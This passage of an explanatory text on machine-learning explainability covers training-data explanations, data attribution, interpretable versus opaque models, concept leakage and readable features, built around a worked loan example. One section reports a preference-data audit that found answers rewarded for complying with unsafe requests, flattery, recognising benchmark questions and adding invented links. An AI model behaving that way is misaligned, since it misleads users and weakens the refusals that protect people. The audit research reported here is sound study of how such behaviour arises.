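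A contribution chart would not reveal this or a bad label. If the lender has labelled late payers as defaulters, the formula will predict late payment instead of default, and an exact account of its arithmetic will only explain how it predicts late payment.

### Showing the account to end users

A full datasheet is too long for most applicants. Anik tested a shorter version with people who might use a system they hadn't built. It had questions and answers under five headings: collection, demographics, recommended usage, potential issues and general information. After interviewing 17 people, Anik dropped the questions about the dataset's creators, funding and maintenance, which participants had understood but not found useful. Anik also added details about who labelled the data.

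The main study had 27 participants. Nine had machine learning experience, eight had a background in computing or engineering but no machine learning experience, and ten had neither. Each participant read about four imaginary systems in random order, along with an explanation of each system's training data. Two systems, one recommending bail decisions and one recognising facial expressions, had data with obvious faults, such as small samples and lopsided demographics. The other two, for university admissions and speech recognition, had fairly balanced data. Participants rated each system and then took part in an interview lasting 40 to 60 minutes.

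| Median rating (range of scale) | Balanced data | Faulty data |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (6–42) | 31 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system (4–28) | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Comfort with the system (1–7) | 5 | 4 |
| How well the explanation conveyed the data (1–7) | 6 | 6 |

The first three differences were statistically significant. Expertise made no significant difference, though with groups this small only a large effect would have been detectable. In the interviews, 18 participants named demographics as the most influential part, and 21 said the explanation helped them judge fairness at least to some extent. Four of the nine experts worried that people without their training would struggle to follow the explanation. Only one participant reported difficulty, which they attributed to English not being their first language.

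Trust moved in the right direction, but the study can't show how much of the change was due to the explanations. The bail and facial expression systems always had the faulty data, and people may well trust a bail algorithm less than a speech recogniser regardless of its data. The interviews help a little. One participant, for example, objected that a stated 3.7% error margin was far too high for facial recognition. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Investigating Explanations that Target Training Data*, acknowledge that imaginary scenarios ask people to role-play and that objective measures are needed alongside such ratings.

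Five participants said they trusted the systems more simply because an explanation had been published. A lender could exploit that by publishing a tidy explanation of poor data. Six others said that facts about the data were not enough to judge fairness, and three of them, all experts, wanted to know which factors drove the decisions. Anik and Bunt suggest combining the two kinds of explanation. One sentence beside the reasons for a refusal, such as "we have repayment records for only 20 people in a similar position", would probably help the applicant more than five headings about the data.

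### Tracing an output back to training examples

Training data attribution estimates how much particular training examples influenced an output. The basic method is to remove an example, retrain the model and measure how the output changes. For example, a very simple model might predict the average repayment rate of the 20 similar Harbour borrowers. Four repaid, so it predicts 20%. Removing one of those four lowers the prediction to 3/19, or 15.8%, while removing one of the 16 who defaulted raises it to 4/19, or 21.1%.

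*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats full retraining of this kind as the ground-truth definition of influence. Doing it for every example in a language model's training data would take one training run per example, which nobody can afford. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result from a single trained model:

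rise in error on output b if example a is removed ≈ (1/n) × g_b · H⁻¹ · g_a

Here n is the number of training examples. The gradient g_a measures how the model's error on example a changes as each weight changes, and g_b measures how the output changes. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average training error curves as the weights change. Together, H⁻¹ and g_a estimate how far the weights would shift without example a, and g_b converts that shift into a change in the output. The crude model's only weight is the average itself. With squared error (halved so that H is 1), the gradient for a borrower who repaid is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Dividing by n, which is 20, gives a shift of −0.04 and a prediction of 16.0%. The true answer is 15.8%.

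H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 4 billion weights it would have 16 quintillion entries. Practical methods approximate H or leave it out, but they still need a lot of computation. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used about 2,400 hours of processor time on data-centre chips for their main comparison of methods on a model of that size.

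Engineers have found good uses for the estimates. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found mislabelled training examples and improved accuracy, and a robotics project that got state-of-the-art results from 33% of its original data after identifying harmful demonstrations. The lender could likewise check the labels of the records that most influenced this refusal. But attribution can only rank records that exist, so the 180 refused applicants get no score, however much their repayments would have changed the formula.

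It is harder to know how far to trust the rankings for language models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on a body of text and another on the same text after removing every sentence they could find with a particular property. They then took the test items that only the first model got right and checked whether attribution pointed to the removed sentences. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property. For words such as "himself", the figure was 30% in their largest model, and for facts it was at most 35%. Many of the other sentences were more loosely related. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". With facts, the top-ranked sentences often mentioned Paris or France but not both.

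These were small GPT-2-type models. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model further on invented facts, so that they knew exactly which documents each answer came from. One established method, TRAK, found about 90% of the sources when each fact appeared in one document and less than 10% when it appeared in fifty. It found almost none when they added irrelevant documents worded like the test questions. One problem was that standard methods average over every token (a word or piece of a word) in a document, although only a few tokens carry the fact. The other was that the usual measure of error multiplies a token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the model's confidence in that token. A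 token that the model predicts with 99% confidence keeps only 1% of its gradient, even if it is the word that states the fact.

Changing the error measure and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The new measure also helped on another benchmark, where the researchers deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained. With TRAK, the resulting drop in accuracy grew from 8% to 40%. So part of the weakness seems fixable, although the tests on invented facts covered only one-token answers, not whole paragraphs.

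For now, an attribution list is best treated as a set of leads that an engineer checks by deleting the listed examples and retraining the model, at least on a small scale. Showing the list to a customer as the reason for an answer would be risky. Attribution methods also disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever one supports their claim. A reviewer should ask for results from more than one kind of method.

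### Auditing preferences before training

Attribution methods trace a model's output back to its training data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead start from the data and predict what training on it will change, so that people can object before training happens. They study post-training, the stage at which developers shape the behaviour of a language model that has already learned from general text. One common method uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the model to favour the preferred kind. The pairs don't record why one answer was preferred, so if the preferred answers happen to contain more bold text, the model may learn to use bold text.

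In theory, the best result of such training is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of parts, one for each concept, such as accuracy, politeness or bold text. If bold text adds 0.7 to reward/β, bold answers become about twice as likely relative to equally good plain ones, since e^0.7 ≈ 2. Subtracting that part removes the incentive. This assumes that the concepts are independent of one another, and the assumption causes trouble later.

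They found the parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a small number of active features chosen from a very large set. Many of these features match something a person can name, such as refusing a request or discussing scripture. They applied one to Llama-3.1-8B and to Dolci, a public dataset of 259,922 preference pairs. They grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters, and sorted the pairs into 512 topics. They sorted the pairs without using which answer was preferred, because otherwise the topics would already contain the pattern they were looking for.

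Each pair then gets a score for each cluster, which is the average over the cluster's features. A feature counts +1 if it is noticeably active only in the preferred answer, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. If five of a cluster's ten features are active only in the preferred answer and one only in the rejected answer, the score is 0.4. Subtracting the average score outside the topic, say 0.1, leaves 0.3 and removes patterns found across the whole dataset, such as preferred answers being longer. The audit ranks the results that point the same way in both halves of the data and lists them with labels written by a language model and example pairs for a person to read. A second version of the audit starts from a kind of prompt, such as physics questions, and looks for what is unusual about the preferred answers to those prompts.

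Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model on the pairs and compared the actual changes with the predicted ones. The first version accounted for about 90% of the variation between clusters (R² = 0.9) and the second for 58%. Many of the prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably. The comparison used prompts from Dolci itself, so it is a weaker test of how the model would change on unfamiliar requests.

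The audit found some alarming pairs. In several, the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request, and the model refused fewer harmful requests after training. Other pairs rewarded flattery in answers about physics, fan fiction on questionable themes, recognising which benchmark a question came from, and adding links, almost all of them invented, to answers on sensitive subjects.

Engineers can correct the training signal in four ways:

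| Correction | What changes during training |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | Engineers remove, or give less weight to, pairs or single tokens that express the concept |
| Reward shaping | They subtract a score for the concept from the reward |
| Inoculation prompting | They add an instruction that asks for the concept, then drop it after training |
| Activation steering | They push the model's activations towards the concept, then stop after training |

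The idea behind the last two, which sound backwards, is that training is less likely to make bold text a habit if an instruction or a push already accounts for it.

In a first trial, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits by rewriting about 5% of the training data. One version of the model mentioned goblins in half its answers on one set of test questions. The corrections substantially reduced the planted traits, although filtering single tokens worked less well for diffuse traits such as formality.

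Real data was harder. Correcting for one kind of formatting, such as bold text, also reduced others, such as emojis and tables. Features from the sparse autoencoder were more precise but removed less of the target. In safety tests on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering towards refusal during training weakened the internal signal used for steering, an example of how training against such a signal can spoil it.

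The behaviours tied to particular prompts were the hardest to reduce. The best correction reduced all four on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the invented links. The audit therefore works best on broad, common changes, which engineers might have noticed anyway, and less well on rare ones that they would probably miss. It also needs a model whose activations engineers can already read, so they can run it before a stage of training only once a model exists.

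### From the data to what the model learned

The fan fiction persisted even after Bhalla and colleagues filtered matching examples out of the preference pairs. They found a much larger group of similar examples in data from an earlier stage of training. Even an accurate account of the preference data would have left out the main source of the fan fiction.

Sindlinger and colleagues found something similar with facts. They removed the sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, along with many that mentioned only one. Accuracy on facts that were well supported in the text fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% in one model and from 20.5% to 17.3% in another. The models could evidently get many answers right without the sentences a person would have picked as the source.

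People also make the opposite mistake of inferring a model's behaviour from its data alone. One expert in Anik's study saw that most of the candidates in the admissions data were Canadian and concluded that the model would favour Canadians. It might, but a model that isn't given the applicant's country might not. Similarly, Harbour's 10% share of the repayment records is compatible with a district weight of −0.3, a positive weight, or a formula that omits the district. An applicant who wants to know whether living in Harbour counted against them needs an explanation of the formula.

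## Using an interpretable model or explaining an opaque one afterwards

For the loan formula, that explanation is that living in Harbour lowers the log-odds by 0.3. It is easy to find because the lender chose a kind of model that people can read. Many lenders now prefer tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of hundreds of decision trees (flowcharts of yes/no questions). *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) attributes their popularity to better predictions. But a lender with a tree ensemble has to use a separate method after training to explain a refusal. If it later wants a readable model, it has to build a new one.

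### Additive models

The loan formula is the simplest member of a family called generalised additive models. Each feature has its own function, and the model adds up the results:

log-odds = α + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

In the loan formula, every function is a straight line, such as 0.8z for income, but other additive models use curves. If extra income makes a big difference to poor applicants and almost none to rich ones, the income curve can rise steeply and then flatten out. People read the model by looking at one graph per feature. *ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024) explains that this works because changing one input has the same effect whatever the values of the others.

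Backfitting, the classic way to fit the curves, starts with a rough guess for each one. It then improves one curve at a time while holding the others fixed, cycling through the features until the curves stop changing. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a popular modern version, builds each curve from many small decision trees. It can also include functions of two features, which could capture, for example, a high risk score mattering more for people on low incomes. A reader sees each of these functions as a contour map.

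Additive models can still be hard to read. Räz notes that people lose their overall grasp of a model as the number of inputs grows, even if every function is a straight line. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the two-feature functions in models such as EBMs have such irregular contours that nobody can check them against expert knowledge. Koike instead restricts each of these functions to a simple, lopsided hill. On six benchmarks, the resulting model was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted two-feature functions.

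*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models with similar accuracy can show noticeably different patterns. One version of the lender's model might penalise Harbour, while another might ignore the district and give more weight to income. The lender's choice between them would determine the reasons it gave this applicant.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a project in the 1990s, which Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network gave the most accurate predictions. Another model, made of readable rules and trained on the same kind of records, had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

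Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule that it lowers the risk of death matched the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the model and sent them home would have denied them the care that kept them alive. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern. The team could have corrected for asthma, but they could not tell what else the network had learned, so they chose a less accurate logistic regression.

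Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on pneumonia records, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. This time doctors could see the asthma term and change or remove it.

An accuracy test would have missed the problem, because the test patients had received the same intensive care. Finding it took someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma. The lender could face a similar problem if its officers had demanded a guarantor from everyone with a risk score above 3 and the guarantors had kept up the payments. The model might then learn that a very high risk score is a good sign. A loan officer looking at the risk score graph would see the curve turn upwards at 3 and could probably explain why.

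Anyone who suspected a problem with how the neural network treated asthma could have changed that entry in its input and watched the output, so the case doesn't prove that only a readable model would have helped. But readable rules or graphs let doctors notice the problem without suspecting it first.

### Concept bottleneck models

An additive model is readable only if its inputs mean something to people, as income does but a single X-ray pixel doesn't. A concept bottleneck model handles inputs like pixels in two stages. The first stage, usually a neural network, predicts a set of concepts that people have named. The second computes the answer from those concepts.

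Suppose the lender wanted to use bank statements. The first stage might estimate whether the applicant has a steady income, pays rent on time and has other debts, and the second could be a short formula with a weight for each. If the first stage marks "steady income" as "no", but the officer knows that the applicant is a teacher whose school pays her ten months a year, the officer can correct the entry, which researchers call an intervention, and the second stage will recalculate its result.

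Training such a model takes examples with labels for the concepts as well as the outcome. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to do it. Engineers can train the two stages independently on the true labels, or train the first stage and then train the second on its predictions. They can also train both together to minimise

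λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the answer)

With a small λ, the training process will accept poor concepts in return for better answers.

### Explaining a model after training

In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued that allowing only interpretable models is often a severe limitation. They preferred explanation methods that don't depend on the model's inner workings, since engineers can then use any model and replace it later without changing the kind of explanation. The loan formula doesn't need such methods, but it is deliberately simple so that a reader can check the methods' results by hand.

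Their own method, LIME, fits a simple model called a local surrogate around a case. LIME creates many variations of the applicant's data, runs each one through the model, and fits a straight-line formula to the outputs, giving more weight to the variations closest to the real applicant. Very near this applicant, the probability of repayment rises with income at a rate of about 12 percentage points per standard deviation (0.8 × 0.18 × 0.82), so a good surrogate would give income a weight of 0.12. The surrogate is less accurate further away. If the applicant's income were 1.875 standard deviations higher, the model would estimate a 50% probability of repayment, but the surrogate would estimate 41%.

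A counterfactual describes a change in the input that would have changed the decision. This applicant's log-odds are −1.5 and would have to rise above 0. Any of these combinations would bring them to the threshold:

| Income (standard deviations from average) | Risk score | District |
|---|---|---|
| 1.375 | 2 | Harbour |
| 0.75 | 1 | Harbour |
| 0.125 | 0 | Harbour |
| 0.25 | 1 | Hill |

The lender would approve the loan if the applicant's income were slightly above the figure in any row. *Methods Overview* considers counterfactuals suitable for justifying a decision because they report the model's actual outputs, whereas LIME and Shapley values are more like models of the model. But a lender that shows only the "smallest" change has to decide how many points of risk score equal one standard deviation of income. An applicant due for a promotion would weigh those changes differently from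 one about to pay off a debt.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are features. The method starts from the average output, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how far the output moves at each step. Because a feature's effect can depend on what came before it, the method averages over every possible order:

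φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, and n is the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't include i. v(S) is the average output when the features in S have this applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in the population. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

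The loan formula has five columns, which gives 120 orders. With nothing revealed, the log-odds are −0.31. If income comes first, they fall to −0.71. If the risk score comes first, they fall to −0.81, and revealing income next takes them to −1.21. Income contributes −0.40 in both orders, and in the other 118 as well, because the formula only adds. That is why subtracting the average applicant was enough to find the contributions earlier. The same subtraction splits the district's −0.29 among its three columns:

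| Feature | Calculation | Contribution | Log-odds so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | | | −0.31 |
| Income | 0.8 × (−0.5 − 0) | −0.40 | −0.71 |
| Bureau's risk score | −0.5 × (2 − 1) | −0.50 | −1.21 |
| Harbour | −0.3 × (1 − 0.2) | −0.24 | −1.45 |
| Hill | 0.1 × (0 − 0.5) | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| Centre | 0 × (0 − 0.3) | 0 | −1.50 |

The Hill row is a penalty for not living in Hill. This would puzzle most applicants, but the lender can sum the three district rows before showing them to anyone.

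Order does matter when features interact. Suppose the formula took off another 0.6 from anyone with both a below-average income and an above-average risk score, and the lender compared this applicant with someone average on both. If income comes first, it changes nothing in this part of the formula, and the risk score then takes off the whole 0.6. If the risk score comes first, income takes off the 0.6. Averaging the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of −0.3. A Shapley value is a fair share of the output, which can differ from the effect of changing that feature. Here, an average income would remove the whole 0.6 penalty, because the penalty applies only when both conditions hold, but the applicant might conclude from the Shapley value that it would remove only 0.3.

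### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. The paper appeared in a journal in 2019 and is still the best-known statement of this view.

Rudin's main objection is that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model completely, nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing. An explanation can also agree closely with a model while relying on different information. Journalists at ProPublica studied COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. They approximated it with a linear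 model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that this doesn't follow, because COMPAS seems to be non-linear and race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data. The approximation could therefore have used race where COMPAS did not.

COMPAS also illustrates practical problems. It needs more than 130 entries per person, and if each has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one. The score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to consider that separately, and Rudin suspects that many don't know it is left out. On data from Broward County in Florida, three rules based on age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate as COMPAS.

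According to Rudin, COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it. It is opaque because it is a trade secret, and the same may be true of the bureau's risk score.

Rudin also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. DARPA's call for proposals illustrated the trade-off with a chart that had no underlying data and no units on its axes. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, Rudin found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the models, finding errors in the data and trying again. Rudin suggests barring opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well, or at least requiring companies to report how accurate an interpretable alternative would be.

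The objection that explanations must be wrong is stronger against surrogates than against counterfactuals. A lender can run even the most complicated model with a risk score of 1 and a higher income, and truthfully report that it would have approved the loan. That statement can be correct without describing the whole model. Rudin answers that the most convenient change differs from person to person, and that relevant facts may lie outside the database. Both points are true, but they also apply to counterfactuals from readable models.

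It is also unclear which models Rudin's rule would allow. Räz treats interpretability as a matter of degree and discusses the worry that simple models may need elaborate, specially built features to compete with complex ones. An additive model with a hundred such features might help a loan officer less than a good summary of a tree ensemble.

The most serious objection to using an interpretable model is that accuracy also protects people. If an opaque model makes fewer mistakes, a lender that uses an interpretable one instead will refuse more people who would have repaid, or give more people loans they can't afford. How much this matters depends on how much more accurate the opaque model is.

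### Accuracy on tabular data

*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. It found no strict trade-off after 68,500 runs, which included an extensive search for good settings.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, ran a larger comparison of 16 models on 51 datasets, which they picked by hand from 1,053. They ranked the models with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of about 91%. These are the results for models at full strength, with several tuned versions of each combined:

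| Model | Elo rating | Average gap to the lowest error on each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network (highest rated) | 1569 | 6.4% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 919 | 30.6% |

The neural network's 277-point lead over the EBM means it should win on about 83% of datasets. For yes/no outcomes, Erickson and colleagues measured error as 1 minus the AUC. For loans, the AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen repayer above a randomly chosen defaulter. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.80, a 14.4% lower error would mean an AUC of about 0.83. A large lender would care about that difference, but the 14.4% is an average over many subjects and might not hold for loans.

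In older comparisons, much of the performance gap between readable and opaque models seems to come from the readable models' use of straight lines. Replacing the lines with curves removes about half of the linear model's gap. With default settings, the EBM (1202) also came very close to LightGBM (1206), a popular tree ensemble, so a lender with little time for tuning might not notice any loss in performance.

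The EBM's rating at full strength slightly overstates how well a readable model performs, because it belongs to a mixture of models that would be harder to read than one. With a single choice of settings, the EBM was rated 1236. But the comparison is also unfair to readable models, because Erickson and colleagues used the features as they found them, and Rudin claims that people who can read a model will improve its data and features. A comparison on fixed data can't test that claim. It also can't detect a problem like the asthma rule, because the test records come from the same source as the training records.

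Additive models lose the most accuracy when the outcome depends on many features acting together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) makes this point but finds additive models competitive on tabular data, especially on small datasets.

A lender that has decided on a readable model still can't easily look up the best one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, usually did best. For yes/no outcomes such as repayment, no method led consistently, and a dataset's characteristics were little help in choosing one. Methods that search for very compact models also took significantly longer to train.

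So it is too strong to call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. On tabular data, the best opaque models are usually more accurate when engineers fully tune every model, but the margin is often small enough that a lender should measure it on its own loans before giving up a readable model.

### Information that leaks past the named concepts

You can learn even less about a concept bottleneck from accuracy alone, because the concepts may not mean what their names suggest. Suppose the bank-statement model gives "steady income" a score of 0.91 for people who will repay and 0.97 for people who won't. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept looks perfectly accurate, but the second stage can use the difference to tell the two groups apart. Researchers call this leakage. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025),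 a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because this helps it predict the label "male".

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage using mutual information, I, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For each concept, the score is

max(0, [I(predicted concept, answer) − I(true concept, answer)] / H(answer))

where H is the uncertainty about the answer beforehand. A positive score means that the predicted concept reveals more about the answer than the true concept does.

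Of two models trained on artificial tabular data, one predicted concepts with 99.3% accuracy and answers with 99.0%, and the other scored 99.5% and 99.1%. When the true concepts replaced the predicted ones, the first model lost no accuracy, while the second ended up 30 percentage points below what its second stage could have achieved. Correcting the second model's concepts would therefore have made its answers much worse.

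Leakage is especially likely when the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy concepts don't cover, so the model may learn to store information about the spread in a concept such as tumour grade. A small λ and concept scores with many possible values both make leakage worse. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to turn every concept into a yes or no before the second stage.

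A reviewer can also test for leakage directly. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains models after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so the labels no longer carry information about the image or the answer. A model that still answers accurately must be getting its information some other way. LF-CBM, an earlier type of model, leaked strongly, while the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

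A low leakage score isn't always a good sign. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four designs. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11, and the fourth scored 0.0017 because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the answer from the image.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having, because real lists of concepts are usually incomplete and a strict bottleneck then loses too much accuracy. When identifying bird species with only 22 named concepts, a strict model was right 47.6% of the time. A model with the same concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers was right 73.3% of the time and predicted the named concepts about equally well. This model was also trained to answer well when given the true concepts, so corrections still improved its answers. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species were also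 among the strict model's five largest, compared with 2.0 without that extra training.

This is a good argument for a tool whose user can correct the concepts and wants the best answer, but it is less convincing for a refusal letter. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that a strict model with incomplete concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. But the strict model's concepts still account for everything its second stage computes, even if they leave out facts that matter in the world. Much of the other model's extra accuracy presumably comes from the 500 unnamed numbers, and a lender using such a model could not rule out that some of them represented the applicant's district.

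### Attempts to build readable language models

Nobody has yet built an interpretable language model that matches the leading opaque ones, though several groups are working on it. In 2025 Chung-En Sun and colleagues presented language models with a layer of named concepts. To classify a text, the model computes its answer from those concepts. To generate text, it also needs a set of unnamed numbers, because no list of concepts covers everything a sentence might need. The researchers trained the model to keep information about the named concepts out of those numbers. In February 2026 the start-up Guide Labs released a larger model of a similar kind, Steerling-8B. People supplied some of its concepts, but others emerged during training, and someone still has to work out what those mean.

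In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections. They could then trace how the model performed simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. Sparser models were easier to trace but less capable. The researchers also struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and leading language models are thousands of times larger.

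Designers who need a leading model therefore have to explain it afterwards, and some popular methods are doubtful. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) suggests looking at a language model's attention weights, which control how much each word draws on the others. But Espinosa Zarlenga cites strong evidence that these weights do not, in general, faithfully reflect how a model reached its decision.

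### When to choose each, and signs of a wrong choice

Ramachandram and colleagues advise data scientists to prefer readable models whenever performance requirements allow. This is a sensible default for the lender, which has a table of meaningful features and must give reasons that people can contest. A readable model is especially valuable if past treatment may have distorted the records, as with asthma. But the lender will get little from the graphs unless somebody who knows the subject has time to read them.

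An opaque model makes more sense for images, sound or free text, or when a measured gain in accuracy would prevent serious harm. It can also be enough if the recipient's question can be answered exactly without reading the model, such as whether a corrected risk score would reverse the refusal. The builders should still train a readable model for comparison, as in Rudin's milder proposal, because otherwise they can't know what they gained by giving up readability. A concept bottleneck is worth trying if experts already work with a fairly complete list of concepts and will be available to correct the model's predictions of them.

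A lender should suspect that it was wrong to choose an opaque model if a simple one trained later performs almost as well, or if the lender keeps learning about the opaque model's faults from complaints. Another bad sign is that explanation methods disagree about the main reason for a refusal, or give a different reason when rerun, and staff pick whichever sounds best.

Some signs suggest that an interpretable model was the wrong choice. Officers may keep overruling it because of combinations of facts that are in the data but that the model can't represent. Engineers may have added so many special features and two-feature functions that nobody looks at the graphs any more. With a concept bottleneck, the clearest sign is that correcting a wrongly predicted concept makes the answer worse.

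## Carrying an explanation back to facts people recognise

A lender that has chosen a readable model can still produce an unreadable explanation. These are the refused applicant's contributions again, this time with the sort of column names its software might use:

| Input | Value | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| income_z | −0.5 | −0.40 |
| bureau_r | 2 | −0.50 |
| district_harbour | 1 | −0.24 |
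| district_hill | 0 | −0.05 |
| district_centre | 0 | 0 |

The contributions are correct, but people won't recognise −0.5 as an income. Engineers design a model's inputs so that the model can compute with them and predict well, and an explanation computed at the inputs uses the same terms.

*Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows the same problem with a model that predicts house prices in California. The unconverted explanation for one block of houses gives latitude and longitude as separate reasons, one raising the price and the other lowering it, and reports a median income of 1.23. The converted version places the block in San Bruno and gives the median income as $34,231.

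Simple models have this problem too. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes work with social workers who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. The model was a linear regression, much like the loan formula but with more than 400 features. Most of the social workers' confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation. One feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE".

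People had picked those features by hand and described them in ordinary words, which is often all that researchers mean by an "interpretable feature". Zytek and colleagues searched 19 leading journals and conferences and found 106 papers that used the phrase or an equivalent, but only 30 defined it, even briefly.

### Properties of a readable feature

Their own taxonomy replaces the single word "interpretable" with several properties. Seven of them matter to people who care more about the world than about the model:

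| Property | Meaning | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Uses words and codes the reader knows | "Harbour", not "x12" |
| Human-worded | Put the way the reader would put it | "District: Harbour", not "Harbour: TRUE" |
| Understandable | Refers to something real that the reader can reason about | An income in dollars, not in standard deviations |
| Meaningful | The reader can see why it would be related to the outcome | Late payments, but perhaps not the district |
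| Abstract concept | Combines several measurements into an idea the reader already uses | "Credit history" |
| Trackable | The reader can trace it to the raw data | An income linked to a payslip |
| Simulatable | The reader could recompute it | A total income with its parts listed |

The other three are mainly for engineers. A feature is predictive if it correlates with the outcome, model-compatible if the model can accept it without an error, and model-ready if it is in the exact form used in training.

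Conversion can supply only some of these properties. One child welfare expert could not see why having two parents with missing dates of birth would lower a child's estimated risk. The feature was already clearly worded, so rewording it would not have helped. Somebody had to find out why the pattern was in the records, as the doctors did with asthma.

Different users also want different properties. Security analysts looking for compromised computers preferred the original network logs to the features calculated from them, and surgeons found a patient's pulse signal more useful than its average. Satellite operators wanted to know which readings were real and which the software had filled in. The lender needs to know this too. If an applicant leaves income blank and the software fills in the average, the chart will show a contribution of exactly 0, as if the lender had checked the income and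 found it unremarkable.

### Pyreal's four feature spaces and five steps

Pyreal is open-source software that converts explanations of models that use tables of data. It distinguishes four feature spaces. To follow the loan example through them, suppose the average income is $40,000 and the standard deviation is $10,000, so this applicant earns $35,000.

| Feature space | Format | House example | Loan example |
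|---|---|---|---|
| Original | As the data arrived | Latitude 37.7, longitude −122.5 | $35,000, a street address |
| Model-ready | As the model needs it | Neighbourhood is Oceanview: True | −0.5, Harbour 1, Hill 0, Centre 0 |
| Algorithm-ready | As the explanation method needs it | Neighbourhood: Oceanview | −0.5, district: Harbour |
| Interpretable | As the reader would find most natural | Oceanview (San Francisco) | $35,000, district: Harbour |

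The algorithm-ready space exists because many explanation methods swap input values in and out and record how the model's output changes. If a method swaps one-hot columns separately, it can produce an applicant who lives in both Harbour and Hill, or in no district. The training data contains no such applicant, so the model's output may be meaningless. In practice the algorithm-ready and model-ready spaces are often the same, because most methods can use the same input as the model.

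The conversion has five steps:

1. Pyreal converts the record from the original space to the algorithm-ready space. The income becomes −0.5 and the address becomes "Harbour".
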